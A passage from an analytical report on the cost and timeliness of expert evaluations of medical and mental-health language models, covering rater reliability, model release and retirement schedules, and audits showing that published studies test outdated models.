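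The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them and average their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number needed. It treats each score as the answer's true score plus an error, and assumes that different raters' errors are independent. If one rater's reliability is r, true differences make up a share r of the variation and errors make up 1 − r. Averaging the scores of n raters leaves the true part unchanged and divides the error part by n. The reliability R of the average is therefore:

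R = r / (r + (1 − r) / n)

Solving for n gives:

raters needed = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If each rater has a reliability of 0.6, reaching a target reliability of 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.2) = 2.7 raters, rounded up to three. If each has a reliability of 0.2, it takes 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16. Cutting individual reliability to a third therefore raises the number of raters, and with it the cost, more than fivefold.

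The table applies the formula to the figures from Jafari and colleagues. It assumes 25 hours per psychiatrist and $72 an hour.

| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Psychiatrists needed for 0.8 | Hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 10 | 250 | $18,000 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 11 | 275 | $19,800 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 18 | 450 | $32,400 |
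| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 42 | 1,050 | $75,600 |

Few teams could find 42 psychiatrists with 25 free hours each. Lowering the target to 0.6 would still require 16 for the last factor.

These numbers apply when each reply's score matters, for example when a team wants to know which replies are dangerous. Ranking models by average score takes fewer raters, because errors that vary from reply to reply also average out across a model's 90 replies. If one psychiatrist is stricter than the others with every model, the ICC used here falls but the ranking doesn't change.

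### Whether to average different schools of therapy

The formula assumes a true score that raters miss at random. Jafari and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in mental health. In interviews after the rating, their three psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold one might make them close the chat. Expert C looked for cultural context and was the strictest overall.

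The boundaries factor shows how this affected the scores. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4, and the average of 3 for those replies matches neither expert's opinion. With a larger panel, the average would mostly depend on how many members thought like A and how many like C.

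This case looks like a real difference in standards, which averaging would hide. But a better rubric could remove some of the disagreement. The original factor used one score for both whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it should. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on the first, and the team could settle the second openly when it assigns points.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from clinical philosophy. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a month later. Someone who explains their scores afterwards may also describe a more consistent approach than the one they used.

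The paper is also inconsistent about how harm was scored. It describes a rubric in which 5 is the best score on every factor, but in its analysis a higher harm score means more harm. Expert C, the strictest psychiatrist on most factors, gave the highest harm scores. If 5 was the best score, Expert C saw the least danger, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a consistently demanding rater.

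Jafari and colleagues recommend asking raters to state their clinical approach beforehand and reporting scores separately for each approach. They also suggest having a human review the replies experts disagree on most. Separate scores seem better than an average for topics such as boundaries, but they don't save money. Three approaches with three raters each would need nine psychiatrists, or 225 hours at the pace assumed above. Averaging is still reasonable when the disagreement comes from ordinary slips, such as a tired rater overlooking a sentence.

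### Outcomes that take weeks to appear

Even raters who agree can judge only how a reply reads, since they can't see whether it helped. Expert A noted that a reassuring "you're doing fine" might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Expert B said the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and a rater has to imagine which patient is reading it.

Researchers have to follow a chatbot's users to find out whether it helps them. This takes time because the symptoms of depression change slowly and standard depression questionnaires cover a past period. The PHQ-9, for example, covers the past two weeks, so two measurements taken a week apart partly overlap. Many people also improve without treatment, so a trial needs a comparison group.

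*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth College, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. They measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, whose depression scores fell by about half on average. Because the comparison group was a waiting list, the trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist.

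Development of Therabot had started in 2019, nearly six years before the results appeared in March 2025. It reportedly ran on versions of Falcon and Llama 2, two open models from 2023, that the team had trained further for therapy. Llama 2 was 20 months old at publication, and Meta had released its successor almost a year earlier. Switching to the newer model halfway through the study would have given participants different treatments.

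A team can shorten an expert rating phase by hiring more raters. Recruiting more participants would make a trial's result more precise but wouldn't shorten the trial, because each participant would still need four weeks of treatment and a final measurement four weeks later.

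## Model release dates set against the timelines of individual studies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each release a new version of their main models about every eight weeks. The thirteen-week evaluation in the earlier example would therefore usually end after the tested model's successor came out. Re-rating with an existing panel takes seven weeks and would finish before the successor's release in a little more than half of cases.

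### Thirty-two versions in 21 months

The table below counts each new version number once, on the day developers could first use a general-purpose model with that number, even as a preview. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is missing because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight weeks earlier with the same number. The table also leaves out the smallest models in each range (such as mini, Haiku and Flash-Lite) and models made only for coding, images or speech.

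Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's developer notes. The dates missing from those sources, for Claude 3.7, 4 and 5.2 and for GPT-6.2, come from the tracking site endoflife.date. "Days" means days since the same company's previous entry.

| OpenAI | Days | Anthropic | Days | Google | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | – | Claude 3.7, 24 Feb 2025 | – | Gemini 2.5, 25 Mar 2025 | – |
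| GPT-4.1, 14 Apr 2025 | 46 | Claude 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | Gemini 3, 18 Nov 2025 | 238 |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 2 | Claude 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | Gemini 3.1, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | Gemini 3.5, 19 May 2026 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1, 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 129 | Gemini 3.6, 21 Jul 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | Gemini 3.7, 13 Aug 2026 | 23 |
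| GPT-5.3, 3 Mar 2026 | 82 | Claude 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | Gemini 3.8, 2 Sep 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 2 | Claude 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | Gemini 4, 13 Oct 2026 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5, 24 Apr 2026 | 50 | Claude 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | | |
| GPT-5.6, 9 Jul 2026 | 76 | Claude 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | | |
| GPT-6, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Claude 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 48 | | |
| GPT-6.1, 29 Sep 2026 | 26 | | | | |
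| GPT-6.2, 17 Nov 2026 | 49 | | | | |
| **Median** | **49.5** | | **62.5** | | **63** |

The median of all 29 gaps is 55 days. Twelve of the 32 versions came out in 2025 and 20 in 2026, so the pace has picked up. Researchers comparing the newest models from all three companies have even less time, because the median gap is 14 days when the three companies' releases are counted together.

The counting rule matters most for Google. A stricter rule would count only models that became their company's strongest, which excludes Google's faster and cheaper Flash models. The median gap between releases then rises to 75 days for OpenAI, about 70 for Anthropic and 236 for Google, which has only three gaps. The median of all the gaps is about 75 days, still less than thirteen weeks.

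Under the first rule, a team that started work on the day a model came out would have finished a thirteen-week evaluation before the successor's release in only five of the 29 cases, and a seven-week re-rating in 17. If journal publication brought the total to 31 weeks, the team would have published in time only for Gemini 2.5, which went 238 days without a successor.

Early access would help, but none of the three companies' release notes record whether outside testers get it or for how many days. A team with a trained panel would need about seven weeks of access to have expert ratings ready on launch day. With only two weeks, it would need eight physicians working five hours a week each to complete the 73 hours of re-rating estimated earlier for 130 answers, and it would have no time left for analysis. The company might also change the model after testers had collected answers from it.

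### How long old models stay available

An old model usually stays available for some time after its successor is released. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and its recent models have lasted 12 to 14 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but warns that a preview may get only two weeks. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

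| Model | Released | Shut down | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 32 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| GPT-5.3, chat version | 3 Mar 2026 | 10 Aug 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 16 weeks |
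| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |

The chat version of GPT-5.3, which people used in ChatGPT, lasted only five months. Studies of health advice to the public need to test what the public uses, so a team repeating such a study on the same model has less time than one testing the version sold to developers.

When Google retires a model, it sometimes redirects the old name to a newer one. Since 9 March 2026, requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview have gone to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a team that reran an old script would have tested the newer model under the old name. In September 2026, Google also limited access to its 2.5 models to developers who had used them before, so a new team may be unable to repeat a published test of Gemini 2.5 Pro through the same service.

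Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models' weights and hopes to make old models public again at some point. Access can also stop without notice. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later and restored it on 1 July.

It's therefore sensible to collect and save every answer at the start, since this costs little and experts can rate them after the model is gone. Saved answers don't help with questions the team thinks of later, as Li and colleagues found in their follow-up experiments.

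### One name, several models

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI offers developers the model name "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and changed the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A team that used the name to collect answers from 20 May to 10 June would have mixed answers from two models.

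A model's behavior can change even when its name and version number stay the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. It recommended that customers rerun any evaluations that used images. If dermatologists had already rated the models' answers about photos of moles, they would have had to rate a new set.

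These changes cause problems when researchers combine studies. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter in *JMIR AI*, Zhang (2026) criticized a review of language models in mental health care that covered studies from November 2022 to March 2026. The review combined the results of four studies under the heading "GPT-4", but OpenAI had released several snapshots under that name, and they behaved differently. In a 2023 test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 percent with the March snapshot to 51 percent with the June one. Zhang argued that the combined GPT-4 result might not describe any single system that a clinician could use.

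Studies that identify the model only as "ChatGPT" are even harder to interpret, because OpenAI has changed the model behind the free version. The publication date narrows the possibilities, since a study published in September 2023 can't have used a snapshot released that November.

Zhang also complained that the review had not collected model versions or testing dates. In their *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) answered that they had collected both and the details were in an appendix. Where a study didn't report a version or date, they had left that entry blank instead of guessing.

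However, they accepted the main point. They described their GPT-4 result as an average over several closely related models, and said that GPT-4's higher sensitivity did not show that it was better than GPT-3.5. They noted that nobody can tell how much of the variation between studies came from model versions and how much from differences in prompts, patients or tasks. Better reporting would help future reviews, but it can't identify model versions that researchers did not record in past studies.

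### The New York study changes its models

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI tools made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better, and GPT-5 came first.

The team posted its results as a preprint on 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. It could work this fast because no physician rated the answers. Half of the 1,000 questions came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, and the other half came from HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

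The researchers submitted the paper to *Nature Medicine* on the same day. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that an OpenAI model had graded another OpenAI model on a benchmark that OpenAI had built, and that no physician had checked even a sample of the answers. The editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians and for safeguards in case the models might have seen the questions in training.

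The team then took 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own GPT system during their work and put them to six systems, the sixth being Google's AI Overviews. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity on a four-point scale and marked whether the answer was harmful or contained made-up information.

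The file doesn't list hours or pay for this work. If each rating took four minutes, as in *CounselBench*, the total would be 120 hours; at 15 minutes each, it would be 450 hours. At the $72 an hour that Hisada and colleagues paid physicians in Japan, the work would cost between about $8,600 and $32,400.

While revising the paper, the team also replaced the three general models with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and queried all three in February 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, so the team must have started collecting that model's answers within nine days.

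*Nature Medicine* published the paper on 12 June 2026, 193 days after submission. The evaluation lag, counted from the release of the newest model tested, was 113 days. Had the study kept its original models, the lag would have been 206 days, and readers could no longer have used the version of Gemini 3 Pro it tested, because Google shut that version down in March.

The main finding held with the newer models. The clinicians gave the three general models averages of 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The clinicians agreed poorly on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20), with agreement about as low as among the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. But most disagreements were by one point, and they largely averaged out over 300 ratings per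 system.

Changing the models made the automated tests less fair, because the general models' answers were from February 2026 while at least some of the clinical tools' answers on MedQA and HealthBench were from the previous autumn. The team probably didn't rerun the clinical tools on these tests because someone had to enter each question by hand. The clinicians' ratings weren't affected, since the team queried the clinical tools again in February for the hospital's questions.

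Both vendors rejected the result. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and accused its authors of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which they denied. UpToDate criticized the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. But OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers, so the preprint is weaker evidence than an independent retest would be.

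### A triage test published in 47 days

A journal can publish an evaluation within weeks of a product's release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), which tested the tool's advice on how urgently to seek care, appeared in *Nature Medicine* 47 days later, on 23 February. According to NDTV (2026), the tool did well on moderately urgent cases but underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. It also showed crisis alerts inconsistently to users with suicidal thoughts.

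Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool since its launch, and says the journal fast-tracked it. The project grew out of conversations about AI that Ramaswamy, a urologist at the hospital, had between surgeries with Tyagi, a student who was shadowing him.

The study was also quick because of the type of test it used. Once experts had settled how urgent each case was, scoring an answer only meant comparing its urgency level with theirs, so nobody had to judge a whole consultation. The scores are therefore less useful for assessing the rest of the advice.

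The 47 days were slightly shorter than the median gap between new versions. OpenAI released no newly numbered version in that time, but on 10 February it updated the developer version of the model used in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT Health received the same update, even this study may have described a slightly older model by the time the study was published.

Other researchers quickly tried to reproduce the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* appeared in March 2026 and included GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had released on March 3. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. They gave other leading models 17 scenarios, both in the exam-like format of the original study and as messages a patient might write. They also removed parts of the original prompts to see which ones caused the failures.

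They concluded that the format accounted for some of the measured failure. This weakens the case for applying the 52 percent figure to ordinary use, although it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. Their first experiment used different cases and models, so its results can't be compared directly with the original ones.

Later triage tests found fewer errors, but they weren't retests either. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates of 8 to 22 percent are far below the earlier 52 percent, but the newer models may have had easier cases.

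*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency, all with high reported confidence. The prompt defined the four urgency levels. Each message contained every fact needed to choose between them, though a real person in a crisis may leave out the most important one.

### Are late results useless?

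The Oxford University study, which tested how well chatbots help the public with health questions, was much slower. It appeared in February 2026 but used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. GPT-4o was then 21 months old, and OpenAI had released six newer versions by the count used here. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the study found AI often gave wrong advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose pointed out how old the models were.

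Axios made a similar complaint about a study of AI therapy that was led by a Brown University researcher and used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a better system can appear a week after a study comes out and invalidate its result.

In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad (2026) called the New York study useless by the time it appeared. The models were last tested in February, and the three companies released seven new versions before the paper came out in June. Prasad thinks academic medicine is too slow to study these products, and that accuracy will matter less to doctors than a tool's speed and its access to patient records.

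Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, defended independent research in the same Axios article. "The only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves," she said, adding that this gives companies a great deal of power over anyone who wants to study or regulate them. On this view, a late outside test is still better than none. By Mount Sinai's description of its study, nobody outside OpenAI had published a safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health in the first weeks people were using it, which supports her point.

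Outside tests are needed, as Powles argues, but an old score may not be accurate for a new model. A claim such as "Gemini came first" can be out of date within weeks. Prasad's "useless" is too strong, though, because the New York study's broader claim, that general models beat the two clinical tools, still held after the team replaced all three general models.

It is harder to say whether the Oxford finding still holds. A newer model might make up for a poorly worded message by asking better follow-up questions, but finding out would take a new study with ordinary users. The 2026 triage tests can't answer this because researchers wrote the messages.

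An old result also still applies to anyone who uses the old model. Most ChatGPT users had stopped using GPT-4o by February 2026, but OpenAI planned to keep it available to developers until January 2027. The Oxford study was therefore still relevant to a hospital whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o.

Publishing faster would address part of the complaint, and the New York team's preprint shows how quickly a study can be done when software does the grading. But the team added physician ratings of answers to real clinical questions only after review. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that this comparison was the most compelling part of the study.

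## How old the tested models are when studies are published

When a journal publishes an evaluation of language models, the newest model tested is usually more than a year old. Three audits from 2026 measured this across thousands of papers. Expert rating may add weeks or months to that age, but it can't be the main cause, because studies scored by software also test old models.

### Age in months

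In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, and found 11,628 papers on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. They looked for model names in each title and abstract, then counted the quarters between the release of the newest named model and the paper's publication. A paper from spring 2026 whose newest model came out in autumn 2024 would have a lag of six quarters.

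The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. A model that is no longer updated ages by one quarter every quarter, so the lag grows unless researchers switch to newer models. If they had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the mean lag would have reached an estimated 10.92 quarters. They switched at little more than half the rate needed to hold the lag steady.

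Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, used exact dates to measure the time between the release of the newest model a paper tested and the paper's first appearance online. The median across 1,845 publications was 474 days, or 15.6 months. Most of the publications were about health, and all of them compared models with one another, with people or with a benchmark.

| Year | Publications | Median age of newest model | Appeared after a successor's release |
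|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 days | 97.0% |

The last column covers only papers whose tested model has an identifiable successor, of which there were 711 in 2026. A successor can be a minor update or a new generation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each release a new version about every eight weeks, so almost any study that goes through a journal will be published after a successor is released. The 97 percent therefore shows how often this happens, but not how much better the newer models were.

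The median age of the newest model tested in each paper fell slightly in 2026, but the age rose among papers testing the oldest models. One paper in ten tested only models that were at least 996 days old at publication in 2025, and at least 1,295 days old, or about three and a half years, in 2026.

Comparisons between years are not very reliable, because Gabashvili took nearly all the 2024 papers from four earlier reviews and found nearly all the 2026 papers through new searches. The chatbots tested in 2023 papers were also unlikely to be old, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

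Only 5,775 of the PubMed audit's records, about half, named a model that the researchers could date. If a paper named a family with several releases, such as GPT-4, they assumed the study had used the newest one available at publication, which makes the lag look shorter. Under the opposite assumption, that every study used the earliest release, the mean lag grew about twice as fast.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues probably also made the lag look longer by grouping "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, since OpenAI has run ChatGPT on many newer models. The 2,070 records that mentioned either had a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. A 2026 abstract that refers only to "ChatGPT" may look years out of date even if the team tested a recent model.

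Vague model names can't explain most of the lag, though. Gabashvili excluded studies that didn't identify their models clearly enough to determine their age, and the models in the remaining health papers still had a median age of 14.2 months at publication. Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) found the same median across 5,343 medical papers.

### Distance in capability

A model's age is an imperfect guide to how outdated a test is, because a small model released last month may be weaker than a year-old flagship. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares capability instead. For each paper, it takes the score of the best model available when the team ran its test and subtracts the score of the best model the team used. The scores come from the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5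 gets 150.

Gringras and Salahshoor used an LLM to select 18,574 papers for their audit from 112,303 candidates published between January 2022 and April 2026. The audit was designed around medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but many of the papers fell outside these fields. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of the five fields, scientific reasoning had the smallest median gap, at 3.09 points, and education had the largest, at 12.63.

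The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year, and the gap between them and the tested models widened by about 4 points a year. Researchers were therefore moving to better models, as in the PubMed audit, but too slowly to keep up.

The gap depends heavily on the test date, which few papers state. Gringras and Salahshoor found a usable date in 872 papers and assumed that the tests in the rest took place 180 days before publication. Among papers that stated the date, the median gap was 3.52 points. For the whole sample, it would be 14.84 points if undated tests took place on the day of publication and 3.83 points if a year earlier.

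If most teams test their models a year before publication, they choose fairly good models that age before the study appears, whereas if they test shortly before publication, they are choosing weak or old ones. The small gap in the papers that give test dates favors the first explanation, but teams that record those dates may also choose their models more carefully. Gringras and Salahshoor do not settle on a cause.

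The sample is also incomplete, since a check of two broad research topics suggested that the keyword search found about 60 percent of relevant papers. Treating "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 made the gap larger here too. Using the paper's date instead to guess the model lowered the median to 9.01.

Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own domain. This hardly affects the sample, which includes only 11 models specialized for coding and none adapted specifically for medicine, law or education. A bigger concern is that the benchmarks behind the index don't directly measure clinical or legal work, so a model that scores ten points higher may be no better at reassuring a patient, even though it is better at many other tasks.

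### How much of the delay comes before submission

Slow peer review accounts for only part of the models' age at publication. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could separate the time before the journal received the manuscript from the time after. The newest model tested was already a median of 299 days old at receipt, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. Of the 494 articles published after a successor's release, 398 had also reached the journal after that release, so even instant peer review would not have helped them.

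At publication, the mean model age was 719 days higher in the quarter of articles with the oldest models than in the quarter with the newest. About 84 percent of that difference already existed when the manuscripts were submitted.

The time before submission can include months when no one has yet decided to test the model. It also covers ethics approval, the test itself, expert rating, writing and rejections by other journals. The dates don't show how long each of these took. The whole thirteen-week evaluation in the earlier example would take up less than a third of the median 299 days, and its five weeks of rating little more than a tenth.

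Some teams start with a weaker model than they need to. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 4,014 papers whose main model had a stronger sibling that was already available and had come out within 90 days of it. Claude 3 Sonnet and the stronger Claude 3 Opus, for example, came out on the same day. The median difference between siblings was 12.63 points on one index but zero on another, from the company Artificial Analysis, so it is uncertain how much weaker the chosen models were.

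Testing a weaker model can make sense if a hospital plans to use it. Saving money is a poor reason to choose one when experts rate the answers, because their time usually costs far more than the model, as it did for Badawi and colleagues.

### Whether expert rating adds to the lag

Gabashvili also compared studies by who or what scored the answers. The comparison covers 688 publications and measures the model's age when a journal received the manuscript or the authors posted a preprint, so it excludes the time a journal takes to process a manuscript.

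| Scoring | Publications | Median age of newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 314.5 days |
| Automated | 205 | 261 days |
| Both | 13 | 247 days |
| Unknown | 410 | 281.5 days |

At publication, the models tested in automated studies had a median age of 261 days. Those in human-rated studies were 53.5 days older at the median, a difference of about one release cycle. Most of the lag would therefore remain if every study replaced its human raters with software.

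It is less clear whether human rating accounts for the 53.5 days. After Gabashvili adjusted for differences such as field, year and the model tested, the models in human-rated studies were 15.7 percent older, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20.6 percent younger to 68.6 percent older. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.448).

That result is compatible with experts adding no delay and also with their adding almost six months. Applied to the automated studies' 261 days, the interval runs from models 54 days younger to models 179 days older. The p-value of 0.448 means that a difference at least this large would often arise by chance if human rating made no difference, not that zero is the most likely value.

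With only 60 human-rated studies, the analysis could easily miss a delay that matters. The width of the interval suggests that it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a true delay of thirteen weeks, and that it would have reliably detected only delays of about six months or more.

The adjustment may also have removed some of the delay it was meant to measure. It compares studies of the same model published in the same year, and the model's age at publication tends to be similar across those studies regardless of scoring method. If slow rating pushes a paper from December into January, the adjustment attributes some of the extra age to the change of year.

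The "human" category also includes raters who are not experts, and the scoring method was unknown for 60 percent of the publications. The true difference could be larger if those publications include many slow expert panels, or smaller if their expert studies were quick.

When Gabashvili repeated the comparison using the model's age at publication, the adjusted difference was significant (p = 0.009). This may be because journals take longer over human-rated studies, for example if referees ask for more ratings. But this was one of several exploratory tests, and Gabashvili reports the p-value without the size of the difference. The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, since a real difference may have existed at submission without reaching significance.

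Models tested in complex designs were only slightly older than those in basic designs, with median ages of 275 and 265.5 days. This suggests that the work an evaluation requires doesn't usually make it late, although the categories describe the method and not the hours spent on it.

### Why randomised trials test such old models

Randomised trials had some of the longest lags. In the PubMed audit, the median trial tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Trials were also rare. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 84, only 58 of which named a model in the title or abstract.

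The paper argues that this lag comes from trial teams' choice of model, not from the time trials take. Of the 58 trials, 36 (62 percent) tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 percent of preprints. The other 22, which tested families still in development, had almost the same lag as other empirical studies, differing by 0.02 quarters, or about two days. The confidence interval for this difference ran from 0.50 quarters shorter to 0.55 longer, which seems to rule out an extra delay of more than about seven weeks.

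But this evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the audit dates models. If a trial used the first version of GPT-4 and took two years to publish, the audit would date its model from the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, so much of those two years might not count. A slow trial could therefore have the same measured lag as a quick preprint, even if the trial used a much older version. Eleven of the 22 trials named GPT-4.

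The 36 trials of discontinued families aren't clear evidence that researchers chose poorly either. A team that began testing GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was using a recent model, but if the trial took two years, the audit would count it as a study of a discontinued family. Grouping "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5 could also wrongly add trials to this group.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials are too few to rule out an effect of research time, but they still call the lag a modifiable feature of study design, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Choosing a newer model at the start would certainly shorten the 21-month lag, but it is unknown by how much.

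### Papers that don't identify the model

Some of this uncertainty would disappear if researchers reported exactly what they tested. In the PubMed audit, 67.8 percent of the records that named a model also included a version, an access date or a similar detail. The share rose from 38.4 percent in 2023 to 73.5 percent in 2026.

| Type of study | Tested a discontinued family | Gave a version or similar detail |
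|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Comparative evaluations | 24.9% | 83.4% |
| Preprints | 15.6% | 77.3% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised evidence can't be tied to a particular model version. The true share is probably lower, because they searched only titles and abstracts, and a trial may name the version in its methods section.

Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers and found that only 18.4 percent said when the model was tested. The share was 28 percent in medicine and 5 percent in coding. For a product such as ChatGPT, the test date may be the only clue to which model produced the answers.

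Many newer models also have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Only 21.2 percent of the full papers that tested such a model reported whether this mode was on. Someone repeating the test with a different setting could get a different result and wrongly attribute it to a change in the model.

Abstracts often obscure the age of the tested models by drawing broad conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent make claims about AI or language models in general, and the practice is becoming more common. A hospital manager who reads that "LLMs" fail at a diagnostic task may not realise that researchers tested one small model two years earlier.

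### Proposed remedies

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trial teams name the newest available model when they register their protocol and then adapt as new ones appear. This would prevent a trial from starting with an outdated model. Switching models during the trial is harder because participants would then receive different treatments.

Their other design proposal is to treat the model as a replaceable part. A trial might test whether doctors make fewer mistakes when a chatbot reviews their treatment plans, and might allow any model that passes a fixed safety test. The finding would then be about chatbot review as a way of working, and could remain useful after a particular model is replaced. Someone would still have to check each replacement, which would take about 73 hours by the earlier estimate if physicians rated 130 answers from each new model.

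Gabashvili proposes publishing the evidence before formal review, as a dated package containing the protocol, model identifiers, outputs and code. Readers would then avoid most of the median 137-day wait between a journal's receipt of a manuscript and its publication. For an expert-rated study, the team could release the models' answers first and add the ratings later, although the answers alone would do little to help a hospital decide whether to buy the product.

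Earlier posting might save less time than the preprint figures suggest. Models tested in preprints were about 109 days newer than those in journal manuscripts at submission, after adjusting for year and record source. But the preprints and journal articles came from different studies, and teams that post preprints may work faster or choose newer models. A fuller analysis that also adjusted for the model tested found no significant difference.

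Better reporting is the cheapest proposal. Bin Tareaf and colleagues want every trial to state the model version, the access date and the settings that control how the model generates text, and they want journals to check this at submission. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Journals would reject a paper without review if it failed any of three items:

- the exact model version
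- a claim that fits the model tested, so that a test of a cheap model doesn't pass for a test of the best one
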